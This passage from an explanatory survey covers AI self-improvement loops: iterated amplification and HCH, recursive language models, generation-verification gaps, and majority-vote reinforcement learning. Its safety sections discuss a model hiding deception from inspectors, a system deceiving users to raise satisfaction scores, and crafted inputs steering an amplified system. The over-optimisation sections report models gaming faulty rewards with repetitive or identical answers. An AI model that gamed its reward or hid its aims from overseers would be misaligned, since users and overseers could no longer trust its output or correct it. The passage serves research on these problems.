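Retraining could still be useful despite these results. The general models are newer than AlphaProof, and their training may well have included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Better weights greatly reduced the inference needed in the same simple loop. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 of the conjectures with a limit below $9 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needed $25. But the results do call into question the value of training a separate model for Lean. Moalla and colleagues note that papers on theorem proving very rarely compare systems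 at equal inference cost, which makes it hard to tell how much of a specialised prover's score comes from its training.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the written statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the same project, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 statements listed as open problems. It proved eight of them and also found short disproofs of several statements that their authors had written down incorrectly, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing condition. As with AlphaProof's inaccurate translations, such errors do little harm in training.

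### Checking proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematics is written only in ordinary language. Checking the final answer against a known one works for competition questions with numerical answers, but not for proofs, where every step has to be right.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) replaced Lean with a language model trained to find faults in written proofs. A further check tested whether the reported faults were real. The proof-writing model learned to look for and fix problems in its own work before finishing. As its proofs became harder to grade, the developers spent more computation on checking each one, used the results as labels without asking human experts, and trained the checker on them. In effect, they ran an amplification and distillation loop on the checker as well as on the model it graded.

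Using a lot of computation per problem, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO and a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. Those results are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the automatic labels contributed. The labels are less reliable than Lean's proof checks. As with a majority vote, extra checks can't correct a mistake that the checker makes consistently, and training on the labels would reinforce it.

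## Iterated amplification: copies that divide a question among themselves

Iterated amplification is a version of the loop for questions whose answers no game result, test suite or proof checker can verify, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person, the coordinator, breaks the question into smaller ones. Copies of a model answer these, the coordinator combines their answers, and the model then learns to give the combined answer in a single call. The standard for a good answer comes only from how the coordinator splits questions and weighs the replies.

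Christiano proposed the method and developed it with two colleagues at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of designing a transit system. A model trained to copy human opinions about designs would copy their faults, and a model trained on how real systems turned out would get new data only after about ten years. A coordinator could instead ask separate copies about usefulness, cost and risk. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The coordinator has to decide how much each consideration matters, and the hope is that the model learns those value judgements along with the skill.

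### Capability amplification and HCH

In 2016, Christiano described the amplification step as a separate problem, which he named capability amplification. The task is to build a better policy from an existing one, using as much extra time and computation as necessary. In his example, a question-answering system can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The system answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person can conclude that sugar dissolves better.

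Christiano calls a policy reachable if a chain of such steps leads to it, ideally starting from a policy that does nothing. An obstruction is a line that no step can cross, because anything built from policies below the line stays below it. One possible obstruction he gives is writing a good textbook on general relativity when each worker has one day and has never encountered calculus. No worker has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over a great many people who still write correct sentences about it, which Christiano thought looked hard.

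If every round worked perfectly, the loop would approach HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that predicts what the same person would say with access to the same machine. Each simulated person can therefore consult more simulated people, without end. If each person asked ten questions and this tree of consultations stopped five levels below the first person, it would contain 111,111 people, most of them working on tiny questions.

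HCH is the fixed point of the loop. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is still useful as a test of the whole idea, because if a tree of people couldn't do a task even with unlimited members, there is little reason to expect a model trained towards that tree to do it.

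### Training without right answers

Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel. H stands for the coordinator and X for the model in training.

1. H answers questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give, in one call, the answers that H′ and X produced together.

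H′ saves H's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. Its training has to continue throughout, because X's answers keep changing and H′ has to predict how H would respond to the new ones.

X starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless. But H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to answer those. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next, so nobody has to supply the answer to a hard question.

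The experiment used five small computational tasks, with a hand-written program as the coordinator instead of a person.

| Task | How the coordinator splits it | Queries to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a variable defined in terms of others | Evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Apply a rearrangement up to 63 times | Halve the number of times | 7,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
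| Find the label of a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks. Ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce each answer before X could train on it. Each amplified answer took three to ten calls to both X and H′. A parallel machine produced these answers, so the training took no longer overall.

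The saving in examples is real, but the two figures count different things. A query to the coordinator shows how to split a question, while a labelled example gives only the answer. Although nothing outside the loop scored its answers, the coordinator could look up simple facts, such as whether two points are neighbours, and always got a correct reply.

### From three shuffles to sixty-three

The rearrangement task shows how the loop climbs. Suppose a machine always shuffles 64 cards in the same way. Let σ(x) be the position to which one shuffle moves the card in position x, and let σᵏ(x) be its position after k shuffles. The coordinator can look up the effect of one shuffle. For anything longer, it uses two rules:

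σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To follow a card through 63 shuffles, the coordinator asks X where the card will be after 31. It asks X where a card in that new position will be after another 31, and looks up the last shuffle itself. This works only if X can already handle 31 shuffles, which it learns in the same way:

| Shuffles | What the coordinator does | What X must already know |
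|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looks up three single shuffles | Nothing |
| 7 | Asks X for 3 and then 3 more, looks up one | 3 shuffles |
| 15 | Asks X for 7 and then 7 more, looks up one | 7 shuffles |
| 31 | Asks X for 15 and then 15 more, looks up one | 15 shuffles |
| 63 | Asks X for 31 and then 31 more, looks up one | 31 shuffles |

Without a trained X, the coordinator would need 63 lookups for the last row. After training, X reads the description of the shuffle and answers in one call. It may have learned a different method from the coordinator's.

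The experiment gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. All five tasks had known correct answers, so the results could be measured, but the method is meant for tasks without known answers. The training questions also had to include every kind of sub-question that the coordinator would ask. Christiano and colleagues could arrange this for card shuffles, but it would be much harder for transit policy.

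### Whether dividing a question helps at all

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest assumption, because the extra copies only have to help "at all". X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. The task doesn't have to be parallel, because the copies can work one after another. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage, which the copies don't.

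Distillation usually loses something, so *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) notes that a round is useful only if amplification gains more than distillation loses. If amplification adds 10% and training keeps nine-tenths of that gain, eight rounds nearly double performance. If training loses the whole gain, performance doesn't improve. Amplification must also keep helping as X improves, but Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent was fairly good at a task.

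Early tests on real material gave mixed results. Ought, a non-profit, studied what it called factored cognition: whether people could solve problems when each of them saw only a small part. In an experiment it reported in 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. They caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

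In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one was left. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the results a score of six out of seven, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. A plot divides easily into passages, but a theme that runs through a whole book may not stand out in any one passage. The model also learned from human ratings of its summaries, so this loop did have an outside score.

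### Models that call themselves

More recent language models can act as their own coordinators. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps a long text outside the model's input, in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and make further model calls, or sub-calls, on them. The table gives scores out of 100. With one level of sub-calls, each sub-call goes to a plain model, and with three levels the sub-calls can split their own tasks again.

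| Model and task | Single call | Code but no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions about program code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, classifying and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about program code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, classifying and counting entries | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
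| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement came from the programming environment rather than from dividing the question among model calls. In the questions about program code, some texts were too long for a single call, and the environment alone solved most of that problem. Sub-calls helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line of the text. Extra levels of calls often lowered Qwen3-Coder's score, because it made many syntax errors in its code and each level gave those errors another chance to spoil the result. The two tasks about entries had only 50 and 20 questions, so small differences between columns mean little.

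How a problem is split can matter more than the ability to make sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made up of connected parts. Its overall score was 38.7% with a single call, 50.6% with the recursive system, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. In chess, the recursive system raised the score from 36.6% to 93.0% without hints. In mathematics, it lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6% without hints and raised it to 32.0% with them, so the model still needed a person's help to divide problems in some subjects.

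Dividing a problem can also protect a model from misleading patterns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on nested problems, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding one. One kind wrote all its work in a single running text, while the other opened a fresh input for each part and passed back only the answer. With enough data, the single-text models did as well on problems like those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer. The models that divided the problem remained accurate on much longer ones.

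The running text failed because it contained shortcuts. For example, if an intermediate value always matched the final answer during training, the model could learn to copy it. A model that sees only one part of the problem can't use such a pattern. Each part of these problems could be solved without the rest, unlike the questions in Tran and Kiela's experiment, where a single chain of reasoning usually did best. Distillation in iterated amplification may have the same weakness as the running text, because X has to read the whole question and answer it in one call, which gives it the same opportunity to learn a shortcut that fails on harder questions.

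*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a model that can call itself any number of times can divide any computable problem into small parts. To reproduce a computation of T steps, each call needs to hold only the original problem and notes whose length grows with log T. This growth is slow, since forty binary digits are enough to number a trillion steps. In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Each call works out one small detail of the machine's state and relies on other calls for the details it depends on.

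The proof sets no useful limit on how much computation is needed. The chain of calls may be as long as the original computation, and the total number of calls can be far larger if the system doesn't store answers for reuse. The proof also assumes that a program for solving the problem exists and that the calls can follow it, but nobody has such a program for designing a good transit system.

None of these systems runs the complete loop. In the tests with GPT-5, the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, not to copies of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 selected recordings of the much larger Qwen3-Coder using the system, which improved the small model's scores by a median of 28% across four tasks. But the small model learned to coordinate sub-calls, as H′ did in 2018, not to do the tasks without them, and it never produced the data for another round of training.

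### The safety purpose

Christiano wanted the loop mainly to train AI on tasks that people can't judge. Developers often train a model to maximise a measurable stand-in for what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which usually goes along with real benefit. A system very good at raising satisfaction scores might do so by deceiving its users. Iterated amplification instead relies on the judgement of a person helped by weaker models. The model can learn to imitate the answers they reach together. X learned this way in 2018, with a program in place of the person. The model can also learn to maximise a score based on their judgement, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way.

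Christiano warned in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep an AI system's aims in line with people's. Giving the system longer to think might keep them in line, if it was already trying to act as people intend. The hope is for an amplification step that makes the model more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

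In comments included in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano wrote that iterated amplification is meant to prevent intentional catastrophes, not accidental ones. He placed much of his hope in corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it and keeps them in control. A model might not need to understand human values in detail to work out that people don't want it to lie to them. He also hoped that corrigibility would reinforce itself, so that a roughly corrigible system would become more corrigible in later rounds.

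Hubinger adds a check to each round, in which a person helped by the earlier model inspects the new model for deception before training continues. The inspector is at least as strong as the system the new model learned to imitate, but Hubinger notes that the new model might still be able to hide what it is doing.

### Whether goals survive repeated rounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his objections in 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky doubted that small pieces of work could add up to advanced thought while preserving the workers' good intentions. He imagined workers who live for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and asked how a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus.

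The only way he saw was for the workers to carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood, like clerks operating a Turing machine by hand. The system might be very capable, but the workers' good character would have no effect on it, because they couldn't tell what the program was doing. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He planned to start with weak models that weren't pursuing anything harmful and to combine them only in ways that didn't introduce a harmful aim. He thought the real disagreement was about how far mental work can be divided, and proposed to settle it with experiments on specific tasks.

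The proof by Yang, Srebro and Li supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. It shows that any computation can be divided into small pieces, as Christiano needs, but it does so by having each call perform a step of a machine it needn't understand, as Yudkowsky feared. To serve Christiano's purpose, a division would have to leave each part meaningful to whoever handles it.

Sudden insight is a harder case. Hubinger notes that the method would fall short if important tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for evidence against his approach. One commenter argued that people often can't observe the mental search that leads to a new idea, so they don't know how to break it into steps for someone else.

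One prize of $3,000 went to an argument about security. Giving each copy only a little information makes any single copy hard to mislead. But a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run arbitrary programs, so a carefully designed input might make the whole system run a harmful one even though no copy behaved strangely. Limiting what each copy sees could then make the attack harder to notice.

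Yudkowsky also argued that imitating people exactly is harder than outperforming them. His example was the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku, who would be easier to beat than to imitate so closely that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. An AI able to imitate a person perfectly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and someone would have to make it safe before the loop could begin. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said his approach didn't depend on it. He planned to have a stronger overseer examine the model's reasoning and to test for situations in which the model might behave badly, though he admitted that both were hard, unsolved problems.

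If imitation is imperfect, small errors can add up over the rounds. In the card-shuffling task, suppose X is right 99% of the time for 3 shuffles, errors are independent, and training neither corrects nor adds any. Each longer question depends on two shorter ones, so accuracy falls to 98% for 7 shuffles, 96% for 15, 92% for 31 and 85% for 63. Christiano and colleagues observed a slight loss from one level to the next, though X still learned the task. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that such mistakes make a model less competent but needn't give it different aims, and that later amplification might restore the lost competence.

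Repairing a mistake requires some way to notice it. Yudkowsky compared the loop to a network that gets better at Go by thinking for longer but is never told who won. Its judgments of good play would stabilize, whether or not they were correct. Christiano answered that people who think for long enough tend to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so AlphaGo Zero has a firmer basis than iterated amplification in general, as Christiano acknowledged elsewhere.

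In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) uses Go to explain that preserving a model's ability and preserving its goals are different problems. A program may try to win but play badly, or it may be very good at reaching positions it rates highly but that have little to do with winning. In AlphaGo Zero, search and game results improve both the program's skill and how closely its goal matches winning, while distillation makes both slightly worse. The loop works because the gains in each are larger than the losses. AlexMennen concludes that distillation doesn't have to preserve goals perfectly, as long as the next amplification step can correct the damage.

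In Go, the same game results correct errors in both ability and goals. In iterated amplification, the coordinator has to correct the model's goals, and may not recognise a problem if the model's reasoning has become hard to follow. Better performance alone wouldn't show that the goals had stayed the same.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied part of this problem by testing whether a tendency grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. They gave models traits such as flattery, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. When they started every generation from the original model, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In experiments with documents instead of conversations, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. When a trait did grow, the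 model usually became less coherent, and one very optimistic model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

When the researchers instead continued training from the previous generation's weights and rewarded the newest model's answers over the original model's, traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. This growth mostly disappeared when they restarted the same kind of training from the original model each time.

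These experiments had no coordinator and no amplification step, so they don't show whether combining copies would strengthen or correct a trait. They do suggest the precaution of keeping the training data from earlier rounds but restarting from the original weights each time, as Polu and colleagues did with their theorem prover.

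## Where the gains come from and why they run out

The third premise is that repeating the step brings further gains. Whether it does depends mainly on what judges the answers and how long that judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones. The Hex program was still improving when its developers stopped the loop, and OpenAI's theorem prover improved over eight rounds. But loops in which a language model judges its own answers tend to stop helping after two to four rounds.

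### Copies that share the same knowledge

A common objection is that copies have the same weights, so a group of them has no information that one copy lacks. Suppose a model M0 answers a list of questions and judges its own answers, and a model M1 trains on the answers that pass. Everything that goes into M1 then comes from M0's weights, the questions, and the random numbers used for sampling. M1 can't learn facts about the world that none of these contain.

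Computation can improve a model without adding new information, by making usable what was only implicit. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a perfect reasoner who knew them would learn nothing from playing. No real program can do that calculation, but AlphaGo Zero used millions of games to train weights that pick a strong move at once. Mathematics is similar, since the axioms already imply every theorem that anyone will prove from them.

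This reply fails for facts that don't follow from anything the copies know. The copies can't work out by reasoning who won an election held after their training ended. If a thousand of them guessed, a vote would pick the most plausible guess. They have to look up the winner, but then the loop has an outside source of information and the objection no longer applies.

Models have only half learned some facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, but with too little training data they could do neither. When a model can recognise an answer but not yet produce it, a group of copies could guess many answers and keep the one they recognise.

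The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers asked about stock index closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write least about lottery numbers, and the models could not reliably both recognise and produce them for any year. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of each fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A group that checks its own facts could therefore keep outdated ones.

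### The generation-verification gap

How much can a model gain from judging its own answers? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a way to measure it. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, such as the share that are right. Reweight the answers by the checker's judgement, for example by throwing away those it rejects, and measure the average again. The generation-verification gap is the difference:

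gap = J(f after reweighting) − J(f)

The next model then has to learn to produce the reweighted answers directly. If training falls short of their quality by at most ε, the distillation error, then

J(next model) − J(f) ≥ gap − ε

A round therefore works only if the model's answers vary in quality, the checker favours the better ones, and training teaches the next model to reproduce those faithfully. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 50 right and 25 wrong, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 17 percentage points over the model's original 50%. If training loses 3 of those points, the next model is right 64% of the time.

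Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had no chat training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The questions included 1,320 school word problems from the GSM8K test. In some runs the model only labeled each answer correct or incorrect. In others it wrote out its reasons before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

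The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K when they kept only the answers they had scored at least 8 out of 10. The relative gap is the gain on each question as a share of the room for improvement, averaged over questions, so it can't be calculated from the other columns.

| Weights (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
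| 1.8 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

Apart from a dip at seven billion weights, the relative gap rises with model size. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used in pretraining, the initial training on text. Their figures don't clearly support their other conclusion, that the smallest models can't improve themselves. A Qwen-2 model with half a billion weights was right 26.2% of the time, and it gained 4.6 points by keeping the answers it rated most likely to be correct.

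The gap depends heavily on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, it was close to zero for nearly every model, large or small. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Davidson and colleagues found that models can check some facts they can't produce, but a general quiz may include few of these. On small sudoku puzzles, most models had no useful gap, even though a completed grid is easy to check by hand. The main exception was the largest Qwen-2 model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were right.

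Song and colleagues also used one model to check another's answers. The gap widened when the checker was stronger. It narrowed when the model writing the answers was stronger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap should therefore shrink in a loop where the model improves but the checker doesn't.

### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. When the models wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on the harder MATH problems. It shrank about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. When the 7-billion-weight model only labelled its answers as correct or incorrect, the gap was almost gone after one round.

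The checker that accepts half of the wrong answers shows how this can happen. If it misses wrong answers at random, each round doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and with perfect training, accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. If it always misses the same mistakes, the first round still raises accuracy to 67%, but the checker accepts every mistake that remains, so the gap falls to zero. A language model that judges its own work is probably closer to the second case, since the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make the answer look right.

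The models' attempts also became less varied. After each round, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to solve a problem in one attempt or a few, but its coverage, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, fell. Coverage stopped falling when Song and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with the true answers, but not when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the checker. The loss therefore seems to come from wrong answers that pass the check and crowd out rarer right ones, which leaves the next round less to select from.

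Some of the apparent progress came from learning to put the answer in the format the test required, not from better reasoning. This is why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain. Other reports of self-improvement that give only scores before and after training may include the same effect.

Combining checks makes one round somewhat more productive. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K with any one of three judging methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The methods often disagreed, so each caught mistakes that the others missed. However, the same model still does all the judging.

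### Training on majority votes

A majority vote can replace the checker. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched it. They trained on the test questions but never used the true answers. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

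The trained models could even beat the original model's majority vote, although majority votes were their only training signal. This is possible because the program takes a new vote at every step with the updated weights, and training on one question can change the model's answer to another. In an extreme case, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its scores on two sets of competition problems still rose. The gain can't have come from learning correct answers. The model may have learned to finish in the right format, or to commit more firmly to reasoning it already tended to use.

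With longer training, the gains disappear. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on votes over about 17,400 competition problems. At first it kept pace with a model trained on the true answers. After 400 to 600 steps it peaked at 75% of that model's final performance, then its accuracy collapsed while the other model kept improving. By the end, the model trained on votes produced near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This is an ideal strategy when the reward is for agreement, because copies that give the same answer every time always agree.

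He and colleagues explain the process with a formula. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer. If training could fully optimise the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous policy. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, and He and colleagues prove that p approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same.

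They tuned five versions of the method, some of which rewarded the model's confidence instead of agreement. Performance eventually fell under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened its preference for the answer it already favored.

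Surprisingly, the model collapsed within 600 steps when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. He and colleagues suspect that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, so even confident mistakes do little damage elsewhere. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on one small test at a time, saw steady gains. It also means that the method works best when a developer uses it briefly, whereas a self-sustaining loop needs a method that keeps working over long use.

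Luck in the first few steps can decide which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions on which two answers start out almost equally likely. Each vote uses only a small sample, so the answer that starts second sometimes wins, and the reward then makes it more likely to win again. In one simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In real training runs, the researchers counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. When they continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

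*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose answers on the 2025 AIME came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. Several projects watch for signs that a wrong answer is becoming dominant, or discard uncertain votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. Weighting votes by the results of a software tool, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes, adds a check that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

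### Optimising a faulty score too far

The collapse of vote training is an example of over-optimisation. A score that usually goes along with quality stops doing so when a developer selects or trains hard enough for high scores. The amount of selection matters as much as the fault itself. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a trick that earns the top score but makes the answer worthless. The chance that best-of-n selects such an output is then:

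| Number of draws | Chance of choosing a worthless output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

A developer who looks at a few hundred outputs would probably never see the trick. Rounds of best-of-n compound, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-4 select as strongly as one choice among about a million outputs. A loop can therefore find a fault that any single round would probably miss.

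Small random errors are much less harmful than rare, large errors that a model can learn to reproduce. Suppose a score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An output that scores ten points above average will then be five points better on average. More selection keeps improving quality, but only half as fast as it raises scores.

How the model collapses depends on the flaw in the reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, one reward was the probability the model gave to its whole answer. Every extra token lowers that probability, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two other rewards averaged the model's certainty over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. In all three cases the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model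 was steadily improving.

One warning sign is a jump in the model's KL divergence from its original policy, which Shafayat and colleagues saw just as accuracy began to fall. They recommend stopping training when accuracy drops on a small set of questions with known answers, which works but requires someone to supply the answers.

A model can serve as its own checker for longer when checking is easier than answering. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, and training rewarded the ones it accepted. After about 200 steps, its judgements became less accurate as it found solutions that wrongly passed. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version of the model that had learned to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than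 80%. Anyone can check a Countdown solution with simple arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to problems where checking takes judgement.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about what the loop adds, even when the checker is correct. Training might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce occasionally.

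In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions.

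To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest word problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems that a model could solve. But in an amplification loop that relies on selection, the model is trained on its own best attempts, so it doesn't get this benefit.

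*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges that interpretation. It tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but as training went on, the model could no longer solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even while the model gains abilities. When the researchers limited training to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

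Neither result shows that a solution was impossible before. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some problems that looked newly solvable may have been solvable before, but only rarely. The difference between impossible and very rare matters less for the loop than it seems to, because either way the model needs to train on easier problems first, as OpenAI's theorem prover did before it proved its hardest inequalities.

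Researchers who studied the models' internals also reached different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model chose but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features connected with reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end. Both findings can be true, since a model could learn new habits of reasoning without changing how it represents arithmetic.

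AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and could learn from the exact result of every game, whereas a language model with random weights would never write a proof that passes. The dispute is therefore about how far particular methods can improve a particular starting model. Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and published training methods, so the results don't settle the question for much larger training runs.

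### Training on a model's own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when successive generations of models train on text that earlier models wrote. It can happen even without a bias toward bad answers. Suppose each generation trains on 100 solutions from the one before and learns to use each method exactly as often as it appears in them. A method that the model uses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and if it is absent, no later generation can learn it. The chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different methods shrinks by 1% per generation on average, so it halves after about 69 generations.

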